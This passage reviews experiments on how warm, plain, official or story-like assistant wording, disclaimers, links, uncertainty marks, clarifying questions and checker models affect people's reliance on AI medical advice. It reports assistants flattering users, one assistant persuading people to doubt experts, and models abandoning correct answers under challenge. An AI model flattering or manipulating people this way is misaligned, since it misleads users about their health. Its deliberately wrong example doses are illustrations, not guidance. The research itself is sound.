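To measure only how tone affects readers, researchers have to keep the facts fixed. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did this by having an assistant based on GPT-4.1 write neutral answers and then restyle them. The warm versions opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional language, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

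In the experiment, 199 people each answered six hard trivia questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question had four options. Each person had either the warm or the neutral assistant for all six questions, and the assistant was wrong on three of them. Participants could ask it more questions, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

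When the assistant was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm than if it was neutral (p = 0.030). For example, someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral assistant would have had about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

The increase was significant only for wrong answers, a point Yazan and colleagues emphasise, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (odds 1.9 times as high) and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). A simpler explanation is that warmth makes people agree more whether the assistant is right or wrong. The increase for all answers combined also fell short of significance (p = 0.077), so the evidence for any effect is modest.

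People who used the warm assistant were not significantly less accurate. More agreement with the assistant's wrong answers need not mean many more mistakes, because people who rejected a wrong answer could still choose one of the other two wrong options.

Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. Checking seemed to be mainly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check other sources.

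Few participants seemed aware of the tone. Only seven mentioned the assistant's warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of those saw the warmth as a reason to trust it less. The experiment compared a fairly friendly assistant with a friendlier one, since participants rated the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.78 out of 7 and the warm assistant's at 5.66.

Flattery may be one of the more persuasive parts of a warm style. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it was the strategy most strongly associated with success, though that is only a correlation.

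### A plain assistant that argues with experts

A second experiment by the same three researchers found no advantage for warmth. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 British adults read about a fictional city's plan to build flood barriers. Experts recommended a budget to cover the project's risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks.

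The researchers made the assistant's tone either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. Its explanations were either general or used analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Its arguments against the experts were the same in every version.

The neutral assistant with general explanations lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. With either warmth or personal analogies alone, the effect was about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale. The assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as the one with neither. These differences may not be due to tone, because the versions also differed in length and readability. After adjustment for those, the separate effects of warmth and personal analogies were no longer significant.

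People's decisions, however, did not detectably differ between the versions. Of those who had first approved the experts' budget, 54–60% rejected it after talking to the assistant.

The kind of question may explain the different results. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a plain style seemed more competent in a task that called for careful judgement. Participants did rate the plain assistant as slightly more competent, but the difference was not significant. In the trivia experiment, people had to choose between conflicting sources on a factual question, and friendliness may have swayed them when they were unsure.

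The budget question had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether tone causes overreliance. Its most worrying result for medicine is that more than half of the people who had first sided with the experts changed their minds, whatever tone the assistant used. A patient who asks an assistant whether a prescribed dose is too high is also weighing the assistant against an expert, though people might be more careful with their own health than with an imaginary city's budget.

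### Four voices for the same health advice

The experiment closest to medical numbers used advice for health workers. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*) interviewed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan in August 2024. These women support mothers and newborns in their villages, often with limited training and little access to expert advice. None had used a language-model chatbot before.

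The workers saw mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations in which an assistant gave advice in one of four voices. For the question of when to give the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, the correct advice was at birth or, if missed, within the first year. The voices presented it as follows:

- Neutral: it simply stated the advice.
- Peer: it added that 84% of health workers in the area give the vaccine at birth.
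- Story: it attributed the advice to Radhika, a health worker in the area.
- Official: it attributed the advice to Health Department guidelines.

Each worker compared two pairs of voices and chose the one she preferred in each pair. She then said whether she would follow each of four more pieces of advice, one in each voice. About half of the advice was wrong. Two of the four questions had a clear answer in the official rules, such as when to give a vaccine. The other two were contested in practice, such as what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a hospital but her family objects.

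The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Voice | Preferred (of 61 comparisons) | Clear questions: right advice followed | Clear questions: wrong advice followed | Contested questions: right advice followed | Contested questions: wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 14 (86%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Peer | 36 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
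| Story | 53 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 16 (94%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Official | 11 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The story voice was the most popular and led to the most overreliance. Workers followed 34 of the 36 pieces of wrong advice given in the story voice, but only 2 of 25 in the official voice. They followed right advice about equally often in both, so the official voice helped them tell right advice from wrong rather than simply making them reject more.

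The groups are so small that one more yes or no would change most of the percentages by 5 to 9 points. The smaller differences, such as the peer voice's poor result on contested questions, could be due to chance, but the difference between 34 of 36 and 2 of 25 is far too large for that. The counts are also easier to interpret than the paper's regression results, which are identical for clear and contested questions even though the counts differ.

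In the interviews, the workers said the story voice felt like a colleague's confirmation. One accepted the false claim that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard of such a rule, but the assistant's answer cited another health worker who had advised the same, and she assumed it was an update she hadn't been trained on. The official voice made workers slow down. One said she already knew the right answer, and the formal wording made her compare it with the assistant's answer and spot the mistake.

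The workers had learned the official rules in training, so they could recognise when the assistant misquoted the Health Department. They had no similar way to check the story voice, because a colleague may well have done the wrong thing. The four voices therefore differed in the evidence they appeared to offer as well as in tone, so the official tone alone may not have caused the improvement.

The same difference would affect advice about acetaminophen. Suppose an assistant wrongly says that someone can take Extra Strength Tylenol every four hours. A user with the packet can easily disprove "The label says to wait four hours," but "Priya had a bad headache too, and she waited four hours" can be true and still be bad advice. A person with neither medical training nor the packet may find the claim about the label at least as convincing as the story about Priya.

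The workers' dislike of the official voice also matters, because the voice can't prevent many errors if people stop asking it questions. One worker said it seemed to be checking her instead of helping her. Another said she stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her over a typing error in front of 15 colleagues. Workers felt freer to ask the friendly voice about sensitive subjects such as menstruation and family planning.

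Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that assistants should change voice with the situation. An answer about a dose could begin with sympathy for the user's headache and then attribute the dose limit to the product label. They did not test such a mixture, and the friendly opening might reduce the benefit of the official voice.

### Why plain and official styles have different effects

A plain or official style doesn't always make people more careful. In the flood experiment, the plain assistant was the most persuasive, and in Wu and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, plain answers changed beliefs more than hedged ones did. Wadhwa and colleagues cite an experiment by Kollerup and colleagues in which an AI dermatologist gave the same medical information in different wording. Wording that changed how capable and honest the system seemed also changed people's trust in it.

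Other studies found little or no effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), adding cues of authority, urgency and popularity to a text did not raise trust, which averaged 3.90 with the cues and 3.97 without them. The participants were highly educated and may have recognised the cues as sales techniques. In *But it sounded confident*, participants rated a medical chatbot as confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. For potentially serious problems, such as a child with a high fever, they were less willing to follow its advice than their ratings of its confidence would suggest.

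These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured different things. People can show more trust or change their beliefs more whether the answers they follow are right or wrong, as with the factual claims in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Of the studies of plain or official styles described here, only the one with health workers compared how often people followed right and wrong medical advice. In that study, the official voice reduced overreliance.

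Readers' knowledge probably matters as well. The health workers could check answers in the official voice against their training, while the people in the flood experiment knew only what they had just read about the fictional project. A member of the public who asks about an unfamiliar drug is more like the second group, so an official style could increase their overreliance even though it reduced it among trained workers. Testing this would require giving people without medical training the same right and wrong doses in several voices.

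An answer can also seem authoritative because of its writing style or the name attached to it. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) separated the two in an experiment where 285 people judged financial advice. Writing style was linked mainly to how people judged the message, and the source label to how knowledgeable they thought the source was. Neither noticeably changed the effect of the other. If the same holds for medicine, a wrong dose written in an expert's style would seem even more credible with an official name attached, and the style would still add credibility if the name were removed.

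### When warmth affects both the answer and the reader

A friendly assistant could both give more wrong answers and make users more likely to follow them, but experiments usually study these effects separately. Suppose a neutral assistant answers 100 questions about doses and gets 10 wrong, and its users follow half of the wrong answers. Warmth training might add 7.43 wrong answers, the average increase in the Nature study. A warm tone might raise the share of wrong answers that users follow from 50% to 67%, as the trivia experiment suggests. The table shows how many wrong answers users would follow in each case.

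| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (10 wrong answers) | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Warmth-trained model (17.4 wrong answers) | 8.7 | 11.7 |

In this example, the two effects together would more than double the number of wrong doses people follow. The example combines results from different tasks, none of them about doses, so it shows only how the effects multiply. The evidence is much stronger for the first effect, which appeared in all five models and all four tests. The evidence for the second comes mainly from one experiment with trivia questions, and warmth did not make the assistant more persuasive in the flood experiment.

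The first effect may also be easier to prevent. A developer could have a model without warmth training work out the dose, have a second model rewrite the answer in a friendly tone, and use a simple program to check that every number, unit and interval is unchanged. But readers in the trivia experiment still agreed more often with the wrong answers, even though those answers were made in much the same way, with neutral facts in friendly wording.

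## Disclaimers, sources and checks on a stated number

Developers can add a warning, a link to a source, a mark on a doubtful passage or a question to the user without changing the model's answer. They can also have a second system check the answer before anyone sees it. Such measures may lower people's trust in an answer without leading them to check it, and people who do check may still be unable to tell a right dose from a wrong one. Few experiments have tested these measures on medical numbers, so much of the evidence comes from other kinds of questions.

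### General warnings

ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products show a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near the conversation. In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported an experiment with 500 US adults, 116 of whom saw only that line. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each of which named a risk of language models, illustrated it with a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with replies from GPT-5.2, and rated their attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5.

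Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks did. Adding an explanation of how language models work had no significant further effect. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer AI over an ordinary web search for medical questions (d = −0.29).

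People's confidence in deciding when to use AI for health did not change significantly, averaging 3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards.

The effects depended on what people already knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two test questions. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew the least trusted AI the most and felt surest about when to rely on it. The cards lowered trust most among less knowledgeable people, bringing their trust closer to that of the better informed. Confidence in deciding when to rely on AI rose only among people with more knowledge, and it fell most among people who don't enjoy analytical thinking. Lower confidence may be an improvement for someone who was too sure of their judgement.

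Many participants wrote that they would be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. For a dose, verifying could mean reading the packet, adding up the day's doses or calling a pharmacist, and a general warning doesn't specify which of these to do.

Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether the standard disclaimer has any effect by itself. It may have little, because many students in the persuasion experiments gave in to the adviser despite a notice that it might be wrong.

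### How often answers include a disclaimer

A model can also include a disclaimer in the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The disclaimer rate was 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, and averaged 0.97% for the four models from 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

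Answers about medicines hardly contributed to this decline, because disclaimers were already rare in them. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions. Across all the models, an average of 2.5% of medication answers had one, the lowest rate of the five categories. Nearly all of those disclaimers must have come from 2024 models, since the 2023 and 2025 models included none in their medication answers.

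Disclaimer counts are far higher when they include advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) examined 908 answers about undiagnosed symptoms, collected from four models in July 2025, and 97% indicated that the user should consult a professional. Grok 3, one of the four models, had included no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test, but 89% of its answers here contained explicit advice to seek medical care.

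*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) counted disclaimers separately from advice to see a professional in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. It found advice to see a professional in 85% of the answers and a disclaimer in 11%, or 21% when the question was about medication. The disclaimer rate varied widely between models, from 91% of answers for Qwen 3.5 Plus to under 2% for 21 of the models.

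Neither kind of message helps users much in spotting a wrong number. In Reis and colleagues' study, all four models recommended care more strongly when the symptoms were more urgent, so users could learn something about their condition from the wording. But they can't tell which answers contain an error from advice that appears in 97% of them. The advice can still prevent harm if it leads someone to call a pharmacist before taking the dose.

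### Sources and explanations

A link gives the user a specific place to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2024 experiment on the effects of links and explanations. Unlike the 2024 experiment on hedges, it used general factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each of 308 US adults answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional assistant, which was wrong on four of them. The assistant's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The sources were real and mostly accurate.

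| Answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) | Likely to ask a follow-up when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 25.6% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones when they saw neither an explanation nor sources.

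Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But when people got both sources and an explanation, they followed 76.9% of the wrong answers, nearly as many as with neither. Assistants with web search typically give both sources and explanations.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one for every question that had sources. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

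Some people treated a link as evidence without reading it. Several said an answer was more credible simply because it had sources, and 29 said they had rejected answers that cited none. Trusting a source without reading it is risky for doses because a tool can misreport a real source, as OpenEvidence did with a heart medication.

Explanations can also expose an error by contradicting the answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. In one, the assistant answered yes to the question about Brazil but gave its population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The inconsistencies arose by chance and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may account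 for part of the gap.

An assistant could make contradictions about doses easier to notice by listing the dose limits next to its answer. "Yes, you can take 2,000 mg now" looks wrong beside "Maximum single dose: 1,000 mg". This would not help when the model has the limit wrong, because the answer and the listed limit would agree.

### Marks on doubtful passages

A long answer may contain a dozen facts, and few users will check them all. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that marks the doubtful phrases in an answer and ranks them by priority. For each phrase, the tool explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it.

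In July 2026 they reported a test with 18 students, who used U-Lens on one answer and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labelled whole sentences as having low, medium or high support. The answers were biographies, accounts of events or science explanations from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For each answer, the students had to check five items, for example by looking them up on Wikipedia.

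| Result | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on text with no error (of 5) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgements about the checked items | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. U-Lens helped people find the errors faster but did not clearly improve their judgement of what they found.

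The U-Lens result is more encouraging than that of Villavicencio and colleagues, whose red highlighting on uncertain words made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The highlighting showed only that the model was uncertain about a word, while U-Lens gives a reason, such as that the model may have confused two places. For a dose, the equivalent would be a mark on "wait four hours" with the note "This interval differs between products. Check your packet."

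The tests also differed in what people had to do. Mei and colleagues required participants to make five checks, so their results show where people look when they check, but not whether marks would lead someone with a headache to check at all.

Marks can also draw attention away from unmarked errors. Some participants said they had read the unmarked text less carefully, and one said he would never verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. If a tool marked the interval but not an equally wrong daily maximum, the user might assume the maximum was correct.

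### Clarifying questions

Marks and links can't help when the assistant lacks a fact it needs, such as the patient's weight or the time of their last dose. Models often miss such gaps, though DoseBench's checklist helped them catch more.

If an assistant asks for the missing fact, its answer should be more accurate, but the user may also become less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting an apartment. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. Each person made three decisions, and two of the three recommendations broke a requirement that was still visible on the screen. For example, one offered installation in two weeks when the requirement was one week.

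| Result | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct recommendations | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, recommendations with an error | 39% | 52% |

The questions raised acceptance of correct recommendations by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13 points, so people accepted more recommendations but were hardly better at telling correct ones from faulty ones. They felt better understood and were more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant did not change.

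People were more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with such an error, compared with 43% of those with an error elsewhere. They named the error in 23% of cases, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere.

An assistant could make a similar mistake with acetaminophen. It asks when the user took the last dose, the user says "five hours ago", and the assistant replies, "Since it's been five hours, you can take another 1,000 mg." The reply seems tailored because it uses the user's answer, but it applies a four-hour interval to a product that requires six hours between doses.

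Clarifying questions can still reduce harm if they prevent enough errors. Zheng and colleagues could not measure that benefit because they planted the same number of errors in both groups. At the study's acceptance rates, people would follow 39 of every 100 wrong answers without questions and 52 of every 100 with them. The questions would therefore have to prevent more than a quarter of the wrong answers (1 − 39 ÷ 52) for people to follow fewer overall. That seems achievable for doses when the missing fact is a child's weight or the time of the last dose, because without that fact even a perfect model can only guess or state general limits.

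### Automatic checks

All the measures so far depend on the user noticing something. A second system can instead review the answer before the user sees it. The LingSante MedGuard Team's *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model trained to do this. The model receives the answer, the criteria to apply and any available context, such as the user's question, patient details and images of laboratory reports. It returns a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a reason. The verdict should be "Unsafe" when missing or conflicting information leaves a serious concern unresolved.

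In the workflow described in the report, an "Unsafe" verdict goes back to the first model with the reason, and that model revises its answer. The reviewer can also identify the sentence containing the error or the place where a warning is missing.

To review a calculation, the model has to check the formula, the patient's values, the units and the arithmetic. Take the 20 kg child with meningitis who needs 80–100 mg of ceftriaxone per kilogram per day. A check could go as follows:

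1. Find the child's weight in the conversation: 20 kg.
2. Look up the recommended dose for meningitis: 80–100 mg/kg/day.
3. Multiply: 1,600–2,000 mg a day.
4. Compare the result with the assistant's answer.

If the assistant had dropped the "/kg" and answered 100 mg a day, the comparison would reveal the error. If it had used 50 mg/kg/day, it would have answered 1,000 mg, and a checker that skipped the second step and only repeated the multiplication would get the same number and approve the dose. Calculation tools can miss this kind of error in the same way.

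Some numerical errors involve no arithmetic. In one of the report's examples, an assistant cites US guidance to recommend a statin for a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL, although that guidance excludes people with levels above 190. A statin may still be the right treatment, but the cited guidance doesn't support it. The reviewer has to check the cut-off in the source to find this error.

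The three versions of MedGuard have 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and their average F1 scores on the team's own benchmark were 82.3%, 82.4% and 87.4%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are justified, with recall, the share of unsafe answers that the system catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, a score of 87.4% would mean the largest model missed about one unsafe answer in eight. The benchmark also covers subjects such as privacy, professional rules and medical images, so the miss rate for doses could be higher or lower.

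False alarms would be more common in ordinary use than on a benchmark where half of the answers are unsafe. Suppose the system catches 87.4% of wrong doses and wrongly flags 12.6% of correct ones, consistent with its F1 score on such a benchmark. If 100 of 1,000 doses are wrong, the system flags 87 of them and misses 13, but it also flags about 113 correct ones. Each false alarm prompts the first model to revise a correct answer, which could do harm because models often change their answers when challenged, as GPT-4o did in the nursing exam.

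A reviewing model can also make the same mistakes as the assistant. Another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, wrote and checked MedGuard's training examples for calculations, so if it had learned a formula incorrectly, it could have written the error into an example and then missed it when checking. This problem is less likely when the checker looks up doses in a maintained drug reference instead of relying on its training.

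Drug interactions are harder to check than arithmetic. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* describes interaction examples in which "Safe" means only that the records used show no interaction between the two drugs. Minor, moderate and major interactions are all labelled "Unsafe". A checker trained only on these labels could catch a dangerous combination but could also produce many trivial warnings, as ChatGPT-5 did in the Turkish intensive-care study.

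### The acetaminophen question with each measure

Suppose someone takes two Extra Strength Tylenol caplets at 8 a.m. and a cold remedy containing 650 mg of acetaminophen at 11 a.m. At 1 p.m. they write, "I took 1,000 mg of acetaminophen a few hours ago. Can I take more?" The assistant answers, "Yes. Four hours between doses is enough, so you can take another 1,000 mg now." The interval on the Tylenol label is six hours, and the assistant doesn't know about the cold remedy.

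| Measure | Fact it would lead someone to check | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes" | None in particular | The user thinks of something to check |
| Advice to ask a pharmacist | Whether another dose is safe | The user calls before taking it |
| Link to the product label | The six-hour interval | The user opens the link and finds the interval |
| Explanation | Whether the answer fits the limits it gives | The explanation gives the correct interval and the user notices the conflict |
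| Mark on "four hours" | The six-hour interval | The tool marks the right phrase and the user reads the packet |
| Clarifying questions | The product, the time of the last dose and any other medicines | The assistant asks about all three and uses the replies correctly |
| Automatic check | The interval and the 24-hour total | The checker has the right label and all the doses |

The automatic check should also stop the original answer because the conversation doesn't contain enough information to show that the dose is safe. The user has not named the product or given an exact time.

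Correcting the interval would not be enough, because the assistant would then tell the user to wait until 2 p.m., six hours after the caplets but only three hours after the cold remedy. The label link, the mark and the automatic check could all lead to that answer, because each can correct the interval without identifying the second product. If the assistant asked, "Have you taken anything else today, such as a cold remedy?", the user would have a reason to look at the other packet, and the checker could count those 650 mg too.

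## What people do with assistants' medical advice in realistic use

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a fixed answer to a fixed question. In ordinary use, people decide what to tell the assistant, what to ask next and which of its suggestions to act on. They may leave out facts the assistant needs to answer correctly, or overlook a correct suggestion among wrong ones.

### The Oxford trial

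*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 UK adults dealt with medical scenarios as if they were facing them at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

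Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the web before it answers) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went directly to a site they trusted, most often the NHS website. The trial ran from August to October 2024 and collected 600 responses from each group.

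The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models told participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
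| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people who consulted these models did much worse than the models did alone. They named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of responses and chose the right course of action in under 44.2%. People without a model chose the right course of action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

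On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of the direct tests but only 69% of the conversations, often because they lacked information. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 users gave only part of the necessary information in their first message, and 7 of those mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

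Even when a model named a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were right. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate this gap. One correct condition was enough to pass, so longer lists had a better chance, and the models may have listed more conditions than participants did. The course of action is a fairer comparison because participants and models each had to choose one of the same five options. Participants also did worse than the models on this measure, although the difference was not significant for Llama 3.

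DoseBench and the calculator tests also give models the whole question at once, whereas people who ask about a dose may leave out facts too. But an assistant usually gives one dose, while it may suggest several diagnoses, so people may find it easier to pick out a correct dose than a correct diagnosis.

The trial did not vary the assistants' wording, so it can't show how tone or confidence affected anyone's decision. But two users seemed to judge the assistant as they would a person, and one explanation was that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

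All three models are far weaker than those of late 2026. A newer model might ask for missing symptoms more often, but exam scores would not show whether its users make better decisions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results also did not predict which scenarios real people would get wrong.

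### How readers rated inaccurate advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied what people thought they would do with a single piece of good or bad advice. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the researchers used these judgments to sort the answers into high-accuracy (56%) and low-accuracy (44%) groups.

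In the second of three experiments, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They had to imagine they had asked the question themselves.

| Average rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
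| Would look for more information (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' answers on any of these measures, so the study doesn't show that people trust bad AI advice more than a doctor's. It is more worrying that participants were nearly as willing to follow the inaccurate AI answers as the accurate ones.

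Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may have been only doubtful, because an answer went into that group even if one physician marked it accurate and the other three marked it "maybe". The doctors' replies were rated harder to understand, averaging 3.97 out of 5 compared with 4.48 for the low-accuracy AI answers. Some were hurried posts with typing errors, so the AI's good ratings may be partly due to clearer writing.

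The three kinds of answer were similar in length, emotional tone and reading difficulty, but Shekar and colleagues did not measure how certain the answers sounded. The ratings therefore can't show whether confident wording made the inaccurate answers more acceptable. The ratings also measure intentions rather than actions, and the participants were not the patients who had asked the questions.

A third experiment, with another 100 people, added labels attributing the answers to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label made people trust the high-accuracy AI answers more, but had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones.

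### Doctors who work with AI

Even doctors do not always use AI advice well. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only slightly. In both experiments, the AI alone did better than the doctors with its help, which suggests that the doctors overlooked or rejected some of its correct advice.

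Doctors may also rate AI advice lower because of its source. In an additional test by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who didn't know the source of each answer rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally, while physicians who did know rated the AI's answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. But the two groups were made up of different doctors, so knowing the source may not explain the whole difference.

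These results suggest underreliance, mostly in diagnosis. A doctor might react differently to a wrong dose. The community health workers in Rajasthan often accepted wrong advice unless it cited official guidelines, but they had much less training than doctors.

### Surveys of people who acted on the advice

In early 2026, a KFF survey found that 58% of adults who had asked AI about their own mental health did not follow up with a professional, a larger share than for physical health. Young adults were the least likely to follow up. Of all Americans aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had done so without seeing a professional afterwards, so nearly six in ten of those who asked did not follow up.

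Some of these people may have ignored the advice, and others may only have wanted general information. In their late 2025 survey, West Health and Gallup asked more directly about the effect of the advice. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 14% of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said its information or advice had led them to skip seeing a health care provider. The article estimates that this represents 14 million adults. That is hard to reconcile with its other figures, because a quarter of US adults had used AI for health, and 14% of that group would be about 9 million people.

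Some recent users acted on the information without strongly trusting it. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted its accuracy, so at least 10% must have skipped a visit without that level of trust.

Many minor illnesses don't need a doctor, so skipping a visit isn't always a mistake. In the same survey, 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe, but people can report only the errors they notice. A later KFF poll found that most people who use AI are confident they can tell true information from false, though the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were poor at it.

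Raynes and Maese report that 46% of recent users had asked about medication side effects. Their figures don't show how many people changed a dose afterwards, or whether the answers sounded certain.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

Doctors have documented one case of serious harm in detail. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon had hallucinations and tried to leave, and the hospital held him as a psychiatric patient.

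A man who had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. His blood bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, about 230 times the upper reference limit of 7.3 mg/L. He improved over a three-week hospital stay and was still well two weeks after leaving.

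Blood tests confirmed the man's bromide poisoning, but nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, but they think the answer probably referred to another use, such as cleaning.

When they themselves asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer mentioned that context mattered but included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The model could therefore give such an answer, but the man may have received a different one.

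The case is about choosing the wrong substance, and nothing in the report suggests that ChatGPT gave him a dose, so it isn't evidence of how people respond to a misquoted number. Without the conversation, we also can't tell whether a hedge, a friendly tone or a confident statement influenced him. Asking how he planned to use the bromide might have exposed the misunderstanding.

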